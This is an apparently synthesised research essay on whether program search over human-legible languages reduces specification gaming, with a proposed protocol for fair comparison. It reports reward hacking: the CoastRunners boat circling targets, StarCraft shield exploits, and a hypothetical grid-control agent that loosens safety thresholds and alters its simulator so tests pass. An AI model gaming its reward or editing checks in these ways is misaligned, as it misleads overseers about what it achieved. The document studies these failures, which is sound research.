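# Does Searching over Human-Legible Programs Reduce Specification Gaming Compared with Raw Action Search?

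## Specification gaming, program search and action search

Specification gaming, often called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. It can appear whenever a computer searches hard for a high score. One possible remedy is to have the computer search only through short, human-readable programs shaped by the way people write and act, rather than through arbitrary sequences of actions or neural network weights.

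The standard example of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way along the track and did not finish the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

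The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, which in CoastRunners meant points for hitting targets. The true objective is what the designers wanted, a finished race. An exploit is a behaviour that raises the proxy reward while failing the true objective, such as circling the lagoon. The OpenAI team had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and for a human player it more or less does. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 cases of this kind and attributed them to the task description, not to the learning algorithm, which is doing its job well when it finds such an exploit.

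Identifying an exploit requires measuring the true objective separately from the proxy reward. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the boat race on a grid small enough to work out by hand, with a reward that the agent sees and a performance score that it never sees. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, and every second cell carries an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 3 for entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction. It therefore collects the same repeating sequence of +2, −1, +2, −1 whether it sails clockwise laps or steps on and off a single arrow cell. The hidden score counts net clockwise progress, so an agent does well on it by sailing laps and gets nothing for stepping back and forth. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that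 an agent trained on the visible reward alone discovers the back-and-forth trick. The researchers had to train agents on the true return to get them to sail properly.

Real tasks rarely come with a hidden score for the true objective, because nobody can write that objective down in full, so much of the careful work uses toy worlds. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), for instance, builds a known gap between proxy and true reward into a cleaning task to measure exactly how much of the gap a remedy closes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the gap by defining two rewards as a hackable pair if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

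Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the boat's score and its purpose to reward shaping, which rewards an agent for steps toward a goal because it reaches the goal itself too rarely to learn from. In 1999, Ng and colleagues identified a special case in which shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Each state *s* has a potential φ(*s*), and the agent receives γφ(*s′*) − φ(*s*) on top of the original reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the factor by which it discounts later rewards. When γ is 1, these additions cancel around any closed loop, so going in circles earns nothing extra. The rewards for targets that reappear don't cancel, so the boat earns more each time it circles back to them.

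*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules, as in CoastRunners, from environments that contain a glitch or an unintended shortcut, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. An example of an environment exploit is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The distinction matters for any restriction on search because taking an action away from the agent may block a glitch but does not fix a bad scoring rule.

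### Searching over actions

Agents like the boat use reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes one of a fixed set of actions and receives a reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the agent searches for a policy with a high total reward.

Raw action search looks for actions that score well without expressing the behavior as a readable program. The simplest version tries whole action sequences and keeps the best. On the grid boat race, four moves and 100 steps give about 10⁶⁰ sequences, far too many to try them all. Deep reinforcement learning searches over neural policies instead. In the 2026 version of the grid race, the network receives 175 numbers, which record the kind of object in each of the 25 cells, and picks one of the four moves. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them so that actions that led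 to more reward become more likely. *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as starting from a "clean slate" and having to learn even the most obvious skills. The result is a long list of weights, and a designer cannot tell why the boat turned left by reading them.

### Searching over programs

Program search looks for a policy or solution written as code. Usually the code is in a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task, which fixes what programs can express. The favourite in this field is Karel, a teaching language that *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) notes is in use in introductory classes at Stanford. Karel is a robot on a grid. It can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers, and it can check whether the way is clear and whether a marker lies in its cell.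 These basic sensor readings and operations are the language's primitives. Here is a Karel policy, with the punctuation tidied:

```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent:
        pickMarker
    move
```

The robot walks forward until it meets a wall, taking one marker from each marked cell it leaves. It ignores any marker in the last cell, the kind of flaw a reader can spot without running the program.

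A grammar defines which programs exist. It is a list of replacement rules, and an abridged one for Karel looks like this:

```
statement  ->  while condition: statement
            |  if condition: statement
            |  statement, then statement
            |  action
condition  ->  frontIsClear | leftIsClear | markersPresent | ...
action     ->  move | turnLeft | turnRight | pickMarker | putMarker
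```

The grammar generates a program by starting with the word "statement" and repeatedly replacing words with one of their options until only primitives and control words remain. The program above starts with the "while" rule, fills its condition with frontIsClear, splits the inner statement in two, then turns one half into an "if" and the other into "move", and continues until no replaceable words are left. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, assign a fixed probability to every rule, such as 0.15 for "while", 0.08 for "if" and 0.5 for two statements in a row. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices gives about 1 in 2 million for the four-line program, compared with 1 in 10 for the one-word program "move". The grammar and its probabilities are therefore a prior, meaning whatever makes some candidates more likely than others to be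 tried or chosen before their score is known.

Carvalho and colleagues start by running a random program from 16 starting positions and averaging its reward. They then make 250 variants of it, each by deleting part of the program and regrowing that part from the grammar. If a variant scores higher, they move to it and repeat. If none does, they start again from a new random program. The search is limited to a million evaluations. It still maximises a proxy reward, as the boat did, but the candidates are now programs.

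### Where human habits enter

People influence a program search through the primitives, the grammar, a preference for short programs, and a distribution learned from human examples.

Someone chose Karel's primitives, deciding that it should perceive a clear path and a marker rather than other facts about the grid. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a language for 14 small video games in which programs can refer directly to objects such as a ball or a target. They point out that this biases the search towards policies that interact with those objects, even before any reward arrives.

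The grammar then determines how primitives may combine. The research version of Karel has loops and conditions but no variables, so a program cannot store a count of the markers it has collected. Gumin and colleagues go further and ban dozens of expression patterns. Most of the bans remove duplicates, but some reflect a judgement about which expressions are useful in their games.

A preference for short programs can be explicit, as when Carvalho and colleagues cap programs at 45 symbols, or it can follow from the order of search, as when Gumin and colleagues test the shortest candidates first. This preference is only partly neutral, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Picking the direction that maximises some quantity takes one built-in function in the game language but would take many lines of Karel, if Karel could express it at all. The preference therefore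 favours programs that use operations the language's designers chose to build in.

Human examples are the most direct route. InnateCoder, built by Moraes and colleagues, prompts a language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of mostly human writing) to write programs from a description of the task and the grammar. These programs rarely solve the task. The system cuts them into pieces and searches over combinations of the pieces, adding randomly generated code so that the search can reach any program in the language.

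Grammar and program length affect only program search, but the other two influences can also apply to a neural policy. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained some of the neural networks in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* on the same perceptions that their Karel programs used. An agent that searches over actions can also start from records of human play, as Meta's systems for the board game Diplomacy did. Researchers can therefore search over either programs or actions, with or without a human prior, which gives four kinds of search.

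| Candidates | Little or no human prior | Strong human prior |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Deep reinforcement learning from scratch | An agent pretrained on human play |
| Programs | Genetic programming | A language model writing code |

The CoastRunners agent belongs in the top left. Genetic programming, in the bottom left, starts with random programs, keeps the high scorers, and produces new ones by altering parts of a program (mutation) or swapping parts between two (crossover). It fits its cell less neatly than the other methods fit theirs, because a person still has to design the language. That human prior is weak if the primitives are bare arithmetic and stronger if they are Karel's. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024), which uses a language model in the search for Karel programs, belongs in the bottom right. Comparing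 neighbouring cells changes one factor, while comparing deep reinforcement learning from scratch with a language model writing code changes two. If the second approach games its objective less, the result alone cannot show whether the code or the human prior is responsible.

### The hope and the doubt

Searching over legible programs might reduce specification gaming in two ways, which correspond to the rows and columns of the table. First, odd exploits may be hard to write. If the only steering command in a boat-racing language were "head for the next checkpoint", no program in that language could circle the lagoon. Second, the search may be unlikely to try odd exploits. OpenAI made this argument about its own boat, saying that the vast majority of humans would try to complete the course, so an agent that learned by imitating them would do the same. Trivedi and colleagues add that a person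 can read a program and diagnose its problems before it runs. This is a separate benefit, because it catches an exploit after the search has found it.

Searching over programs may not reduce specification gaming, because many exploits are short and easy to write. In the grid boat race, with the four moves as primitives, the exploit is a loop of two instructions: right, left. An honest lap is a loop of eight: right, right, down, down, left, left, up, up. A search that tries short programs first will find the exploit first, and the lap won't replace it because it scores no higher. Adding a primitive that means "next cell clockwise" would make the honest lap the shorter program, so the result can depend on a single primitive. Other known exploits can also be described in a sentence and would probably take only a few lines to program. Dharna and colleagues recount how agents in the strategy game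 StarCraft II, rewarded for damaging enemy shields, let the shields regenerate and then damaged them again. In NetHack, a dungeon game, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of pursuing the game's goal. People take shortcuts too, and Krakovna and colleagues' first everyday example of specification gaming is a student who copies another's homework.

One of the games that Gumin and colleagues built rewards a character for pressing a button, and a neural policy learned to circle the button and press it rapidly. Program search found the same behaviour, but the language did not let programs press as often, and the best program scored 24 against the neural policy's 157. The game has no separate measure of what its designers wanted, so the circling could be an exploit or just good play. If it was an exploit, the language limited how much it scored but did not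 keep the search from finding it.

Restricting a search to short programs might also reduce specification gaming simply because the search becomes worse at finding high-scoring solutions of any kind, including legitimate ones. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, while a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted.

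## How restricting the search could prevent gaming

A domain-specific language changes the set of policies a search can choose from. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) treats neural networks and programs alike in this way. A network architecture defines a set with one policy for each setting of its weights, and a language defines a set with one policy for each program. The search looks for the highest return within the set it is given, so whether a restriction can prevent gaming depends on which policies it leaves in that set.

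### Hackable pairs of rewards

Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. Skalse and colleagues define a hackable pair relative to a set of policies. A proxy and a true reward are hackable on the set if it contains two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on it, and no improvement in the proxy can make the true result worse. A tie on either reward doesn't count as a reversal.

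Two rewards are unhackable if they put all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. In both cases, the rewards can never rank two policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues, who call the second kind of reward trivial, proved that these are the only unhackable cases if policies may choose their actions at random and the set contains all such policies.

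The proof is easiest to follow for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the outcome. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Some policy must be the best on both, because otherwise the best policy on one reward and the best on the other would form a reversed pair. Some policy must also be the worst on both, for the same reason. A fair coin toss between the best and the worst then lands halfway up the possible range on each reward. If another policy sits 30 percent of the way up the range on the proxy and 70 percent of the way up on the true reward, it forms a reversed pair with the coin toss, which scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. A suitably weighted coin gives the same kind of reversal for any policy that sits at different heights on the two rewards. So every policy must sit at the same height on both, and the two rewards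 order all policies identically.

This argument doesn't work for most learned policies, because they make a new random choice at every step. In a hallway, such a policy chooses left or right again and again rather than picking one direction and keeping to it. For these policies, Skalse and colleagues used visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If a policy gives every action some chance, small changes to its probabilities can shift the visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless both rewards rise in exactly the same direction, one of these small changes raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

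This argument applies to any set that contains a small region of policies around one starting point, including the set of all policies within some margin of the best proxy score and the set of all policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic. A neural policy that outputs action probabilities will usually have such a region if the network is flexible enough. For that kind of action search, a nontrivial proxy is hackable unless it orders policies exactly as the true objective does, and no designer can expect that of a proxy.

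Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict", though. A single reversed pair makes the rewards hackable, even if no search would ever find it. They give the example of an agent that learns to wash dishes. It is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues proved, however, that if the set of policies is finite, every true reward has another reward that is unhackable with it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Gradually turning the true reward into its negative eventually reverses every ranking. Because the set is finite, there is a first moment when some pair of policies becomes tied, and no pair has reversed by then. The reward at that moment therefore ties some policies that the true reward separates, but reverses none. This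 argument fails for a continuous set because some policies are so close together that their ranking reverses as soon as the reward starts to change.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this theorem. The policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, but those of two policies always do. With only two policies, a second reward can keep their order, reverse it or tie them, and a tie makes it trivial. The guarantee therefore starts at three policies. The paper similarly defines a simulator as exploitable if two policies rank in the opposite order in reality. It found no matching guarantee for finite sets of policies in simulators, so the theory is less useful against simulator glitches than against flawed scoring rules.

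Program search usually chooses from a finite set of programs. Moraes and colleagues note that a language can define infinitely many programs, but Carvalho and colleagues limit the length, nesting and chaining of their Karel programs. This is not an advantage over every kind of action search, because some action searches also choose from a finite set. For example, with four actions and 20 steps there are 4²⁰ possible action sequences, or about a trillion.

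More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designer's own proxy may still be hackable. Consider a finite set of three policies for the CoastRunners boat: finish the race, circle the lagoon, and drift. Circling beats finishing on the game's score but loses to it on the true objective, so the two rewards form a hackable pair. A proxy that gave finishing and circling equal reward, and drifting none, would be unhackable but useless, because circling would score as well as finishing. If the designer instead keeps the game's score and removes circling from the set, finishing beats drifting on both rewards, so the pair is no longer hackable.

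### A cleaning robot with a small language

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definition with a robot that chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner's true reward are an unhackable pair. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

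The following extension is illustrative and not from their paper. The proxy still rewards only cleaning the attic, but the robot now has a language with one command, "clean the first k rooms", where the rooms are ordered attic, bedroom, kitchen and k runs from 0 to 3.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True objective | Expressible as "first k rooms"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | Yes |
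| Bedroom | 0 | 1 | No |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | No |
| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 | No |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 | No |
| All three | 1 | 3 | Yes |

As k increases across the four expressible policies, the true value rises and the proxy never falls, so the pair is unhackable. The pair is hackable in a different language with only two commands, "clean only the attic" and "clean all but the attic". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that the chance of a viable hack increases greatly with the complexity of an agent and its available strategies. Removing policies from a given set can never create a reversal. But here the pair is hackable with two programs and unhackable with four, so the number of programs is not enough to tell whether a language prevents hacking.

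The result is also fragile, because adding a coin toss to the "first k rooms" language makes the pair hackable again. A program that tosses a coin to choose between cleaning nothing and cleaning everything earns, on average, 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true objective. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

Even without the coin toss, the robot can game its reward. Cleaning the attic earns the full proxy reward, so the robot can stop there, with a third of the job done. The definition allows this because unhackability only ensures that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true one, not that the highest proxy score comes with a good result. If the search breaks ties at random, the robot cleans two rooms on average, the same as if it could choose from all eight policies. The restriction made the pair unhackable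 without changing the average outcome. The reversals it removed all involved policies that skip the attic, and a search for proxy reward would not have chosen those anyway.

A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues comes closer to what the owner cares about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as follows. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference is a robot that picks k at random and cleans 1.5 rooms on average. A robot that stops after the attic cleans only one room, so it counts as hacking. Neither definition measures harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent with having no agent at all. By that standard, the robot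 that stops after the attic is still an improvement, because one room is clean instead of none.

To stop the robot from quitting early, the language would have to leave out k = 1 and k = 2. If the robot could only "clean nothing" or "clean everything", it would clean the whole house even with the same faulty proxy. But to write that language, the designer would have to know that all three rooms matter, and could use that knowledge to fix the reward instead. Restricting the language is useful when it is easier to specify sensible behavior than to score every outcome correctly. The restriction also doesn't depend on readable code, because an agent with only those two actions would behave just as well.

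### A preference for short programs

A search can also keep every policy available but try some sooner or more often, for example by preferring short programs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this kind of preference a soft bias, and calls ruling solutions out a restriction bias.

Its strength is easiest to measure in bits. A candidate with a prior probability of 1 in 2ᵇ takes b bits to describe, so each extra bit halves its probability. An action sequence that picks one of four actions at each of 20 steps takes 2 bits per step, or 40 bits in total, whether it finishes a race or goes in circles. Programs, however, vary in the number of bits they take. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) notes that multiplying the probabilities of a program's parts favors short descriptions, since every part multiplies the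 total by a number below 1.

In a toy boat race on a grid, the boat starts in open water, where targets worth points keep reappearing. From there, a winding channel one cell wide leads to the finish. The options on each line of this grammar are equally likely, so a choice between two takes 1 bit and a choice among four takes 2.

```
program  ->  forever: body                                    0 bits
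body     ->  step | step, then body                           1 bit
step     ->  action | if test: step, else: step               1 bit
test     ->  wallAhead | wallLeft | wallRight | targetAhead   2 bits
action   ->  forward | turnLeft | turnRight | wait            2 bits
```

Here is a program that drives in circles through the targets:

```
forever:
    forward
    turnLeft
```

And here is one that finishes the course:

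```
forever:
    if wallAhead:
        if wallLeft: turnRight
        else: turnLeft
    else: forward
```

The circling program takes 8 bits. Each of its two steps uses 1 bit for the choice in "body", 1 bit to choose an action over a test, and 2 bits for the action itself. The finishing program takes 16 bits. It uses 1 bit for its single outer step, 3 bits for each of its two tests (1 to choose "if" and 2 to choose what to test), and 3 bits for each of its three actions. The grammar therefore makes the circling exploit 2⁸, or 256, times as likely as the intended solution, whereas the two were equally likely as action sequences. Turning right instead of left, or turning before moving, gives three more circling programs of the same length.

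The grammar also makes the honest solution far easier to find. A random draw produces the finishing program about once in 65,000 tries, while it produces a particular 20-step action sequence about once in a trillion. Deep reinforcement learning does not draw sequences at random, so the one-in-a-trillion figure applies only to the simplest kind of action search. Searching over short programs makes both the honest solution and the exploit easier to find, but it helps more with the exploit.

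As on the ring track, changing a single primitive can reverse which program is more likely. If we replace "wait" with "toCheckpoint", which moves the boat one cell towards the next checkpoint, the program "forever: toCheckpoint" finishes the course. It is 4 bits long, while the circling program is still 8, so the intended solution is now 16 times as likely as circling.

### Excluding an exploit or making it less likely

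The boat can still circle in the improved language. If the search maximises the game's points minus 1 point for every bit of program length, the finishing program starts 4 points ahead because it is 4 bits shorter, and circling overtakes it once it earns more than 4 extra points in the game. If the search uses the grammar only to decide what to try and ignores length when it compares scores, a large enough search will eventually find even an unlikely exploit. If "toCheckpoint" is the only action in the language, no program can make the boat circle, however many points circling would earn or however long the search runs.

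Wilson recommends soft biases over restrictions for learning from data, because a restriction may rule out the truth, while a soft bias gives way to strong enough evidence. In one demonstration, degree-15 polynomials with a growing penalty on the higher powers fitted the data at least as well as every alternative Wilson tried, with little or plenty of data and with simple or complex underlying curves. This advice assumes that the data point towards the right answer. With a flawed proxy, the evidence that overrides the bias may be the extra points from an exploit, in which case the soft bias fails to prevent gaming.

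The mathematical case for simplicity has the same limit. Wilson presents a standard bound on how a solution h will perform on new cases:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

R̂(h) is the average loss on n training cases, R(h) is the expected loss on new cases of the same kind, Δ is the range of the loss, P(h) is the prior probability of h, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A shorter program has a larger P(h) and so a tighter bound. In the original boat language, with 1,000 random training courses, a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.07 for the circling program and 0.08 for the finishing program. But both R and R̂ measure the proxy loss. The bound is therefore slightly tighter on how well the circling program will collect points on new courses, but it doesn't cover whether a program will finish them.

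How likely the exploit is relative to the intended solution matters even when the proxy scores the intended solution higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analysed policy gradient methods, which train a policy by gradually making high-scoring outputs more likely. In its analysis, the policy can stall near a bad output that starts out more likely than the best one and earns a proxy reward between the policy's current average and the best output's reward. By this reasoning, rewarding finishing slightly more than circling might not be enough if the policy starts out 256 times as likely to circle.

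### When a restriction should help

Restricting the search should reduce gaming if the search can find a program for the intended solution, and if the exploit either has no program or is much less likely than the intended solution.

The condition on the exploit applies to every behaviour that would outscore the intended one, including those nobody has thought of. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresees either trick can patch the reward, but Marklund et al. argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. A language, by contrast,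 allows only what its primitives can express. One with no command for changing thresholds or editing the simulator would block both tricks and others of the same kind that the designer had not foreseen. It would not block an exploit built from the remaining commands, and evolved programs have produced many simple exploits.

The restricted language must also be able to express the intended solution. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for simple classes concern finding the best candidate in the class, and the best candidate "might still not be very good". A simpler class makes stronger assumptions, so the designer has to use knowledge of the task to limit how far to simplify. If a language for steering a boat has no way to respond to a bend, the best program in it may collect targets near the start, because no program can finish the race.

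For some tasks, researchers can prove that a good program exists. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proved that a large class of grid worlds have optimal programs whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of regions in the grid. It left open how a computer could learn such programs.

Carvalho and colleagues found that a search can miss better programs in its own search space. In a Karel task called DoorKey, a robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a door, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal behind the door. Three methods searched a space of number vectors that a neural network decodes into programs, and all three stopped at 0.5. To check whether the space held anything better, the researchers took a program that scored about 0.94, found by searching over code directly, and translated it into a vector. The vector decoded into a different program, which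 scored −0.5. A search starting from that vector still reached 0.72, so the space did contain better programs, although hill climbing from 10,000 random starting points had missed them. In DoorKey, missing them only left the task unfinished. Where an exploit is easier to reach than the intended program, a search with the same weakness would return the exploit.

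## How to compare program search with action search fairly

If program search finds fewer exploits than action search, the cause may be the language, the human prior or just a weaker search. Someone deciding whether to restrict search to programs needs an experiment that distinguishes these explanations.

### A test protocol

Both searches need the same inputs. A program that can only test whether the way ahead is clear has less information than a network that receives every cell of the grid. If the network then games the specification, the cause may be a detail that the program did not receive. The experimenter can avoid this by giving the network the results of the program's tests instead of the full grid.

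Both agents should also have the same actions and be able to act equally often. If the programs in a boat-racing game can use a command that steers the boat toward the next checkpoint, the neural policy should have that command too. Otherwise the experimenter may credit program search with an improvement that came from the command.

The two searches should maximise the same proxy reward, because changing the weights in a reward changes which exploits increase it. They should also have the same budget, since a search that scores ten times as many candidates will find more exploits just by looking at more behaviour. The budget should include training any network that guides the program search and the trial runs used to tune the settings.

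A fair comparison needs to measure the true objective separately from the proxy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward in everyday engineering. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* shows that a proxy can barely distinguish covering dirt from removing it. The proxy in its cleaning task is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, so the robot can score well either by carrying dirt to a bin or by covering it with a rug. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covers dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true objective, while one that delivers dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6.

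The experimenter should also decide what counts as an exploit before seeing the results. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' test, which counts a policy trained on the proxy as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than a reference policy. This test can also catch policies that are just incompetent. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), language models played the grid boat race, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged −19.0 on the visible reward and −14.0 on the hidden score. It may well fall below a sensible reference policy on the hidden score, but its visible reward was too low to suggest gaming. Requiring the policy to beat the reference on the proxy as well would exclude such cases and make the two policies a reversed pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

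*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, lists what a report of exploit rates should state, including the unit of analysis, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for judging exploits, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole.

A fair comparison runs each method with several random seeds, because training runs that differ only in their seed can end in different behaviour. If a method games its reward in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no exploit in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After three runs with no exploit, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p is therefore about 63 percent, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. After thirty such runs, the limit is about 10 percent.

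A comparison at equal budget can still mislead if one search is stronger. Suppose that after a million evaluations a neural policy scores 90 on the proxy and 20 on the true objective, while the best program scores 60 and 50. The program looks safer, but the neural policy may also have scored 60 and 50 earlier in training, so stopping it then would have given the same result. The experimenter should record both scores throughout each search and plot the true score against the proxy score. If the two curves coincide, the program search only optimised the proxy more slowly. If the program's curve is higher, weaker optimisation can't explain the difference.

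This check cannot cover scores that only one method reaches. In Gumin and colleagues' button-pressing game, the best program scored far below the neural policy, so there was no program to compare with the policy at its highest scores.

A comparison at equal proxy scores can still be unfair if the training differed. In the cleaning task, a network trained on the proxy alone and one trained with an added penalty for covering or abandoning dirt both finished with a proxy score of 23, but their true scores were 0 and 2, respectively. (The paper also reports that they gained 2 and 3 proxy points from the same starting layout, which is inconsistent with equal final scores.) The second network trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations by an honest policy. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote those demonstrations partway through training,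 and true performance fell back towards the first network's level. The penalty may therefore explain only part of the difference in true score. Each result also comes from a single run on a single layout.

Lastly, someone has to look at what the winners do, even when they score well on the true objective. One task that Çağatan and Zhao adapted has a tile that can shut the agent down, and the hidden score measures whether the agent resists. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3, about the maximum. Its moves and reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect and walked into it. After the shutdown, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

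### How Verma and colleagues searched for programs

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) is an influential comparison of programs and neural policies in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The driver reads 29 sensors and sets the accelerator and steering. The reward depends on the car's speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the centre line.

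The search for programs begins with a sketch, a grammar written by a person that fixes the general shape of the program. For TORCS, the sketch allows programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering device for moving a sensor reading towards a target. The output of each controller is

c₁ × (target − latest reading) + c₂ × (sum of the last five gaps between target and reading) + c₃ × (previous reading − latest reading)

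The search has to find the constants and the conditions for switching from one controller to another.

It doesn't look for them by maximising reward directly, because a program's reward can change erratically when the program changes slightly. Instead, Verma and colleagues first trained a neural policy with deep reinforcement learning and then searched for a program that imitated it:

1. The network drives a lap, and the system records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
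2. The search generates program templates with blank constants, trying shorter ones first, and fills in the constants so that the program's actions come as close as possible to the network's. It starts from whichever of these programs earns the most reward on the track.
3. The current program drives a lap. For every situation it meets, the network supplies the action that it would have taken, and the system adds these examples to the record.
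4. The search tries programs with a similar structure and moves to the one that best imitates the network on the enlarged record. It repeats the last two steps until the reward stops improving.

The third step matters because a half-finished program may steer towards a wall. The network never got into that situation, so its demonstrations don't show how to escape it.

One program found in this way controls the accelerator. In plain words, it reads:

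```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
    move engine speed towards 0.44
else:
    move engine speed towards 0.40
```

It uses two of the 29 sensors, and a person can see at a glance what it does.

The program search depended heavily on other parts of the method. On the easier of two training tracks, the full method found a program that lapped in 1:01.6. Without the neural guide, the best program took 2:07. Without the sketch, 12 hours of searching found no program that could complete the race. The result was the same without the extra laps in the third step. The program search thus drew on a human's judgement that racing calls for PID controllers, as well as what the network had learned. Its total budget was also larger, because it included training the network. If the network had learned an exploit, the search would have been looking for a program that imitated it.

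The neural policies lapped both training tracks faster than the programs, but they crashed on four unseen tracks that the programs finished. The programs also steered more smoothly, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on the easier track, against 0.60 for the neural policies. Verma and colleagues suggested that a well-designed sketch can act as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a policy from fitting its training conditions too closely.

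### Slower neural policies on the same tracks

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* tested another explanation, that the programs handled sharper turns because they drove more slowly. This criticism comes from within the field, since the paper is from the group of Levi Lelis, who co-authored Carvalho and colleagues' work on program search for Karel.

The researchers trained new neural policies with the reward

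β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The first term pays for speed along the track, and the other two penalise sideways motion and straying from the centre. The original reward has β = 1. Setting β to 0.5 halves the payment for speed but leaves the penalties alone, so the car learns to drive more cautiously.

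| Track | Program | Neural, β = 1 | Neural, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (unseen) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 finished) |
| E-Road (unseen) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13 finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (unseen) | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4 finished) |
| Ruudskogen (unseen) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4 finished) |

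On the first pair of unseen tracks, 76 and 69 percent of the cautious policies finished. These percentages exclude the runs that never learned to lap the training track, which were 17 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg. If every run is counted, a third of the cautious policies finished G-Track-2. All three program runs finished every unseen track, but that is a small sample. If each program were only as likely to finish G-Track-2 as a cautious policy that had learned to lap its training track, all three would still finish 46 percent of the time.

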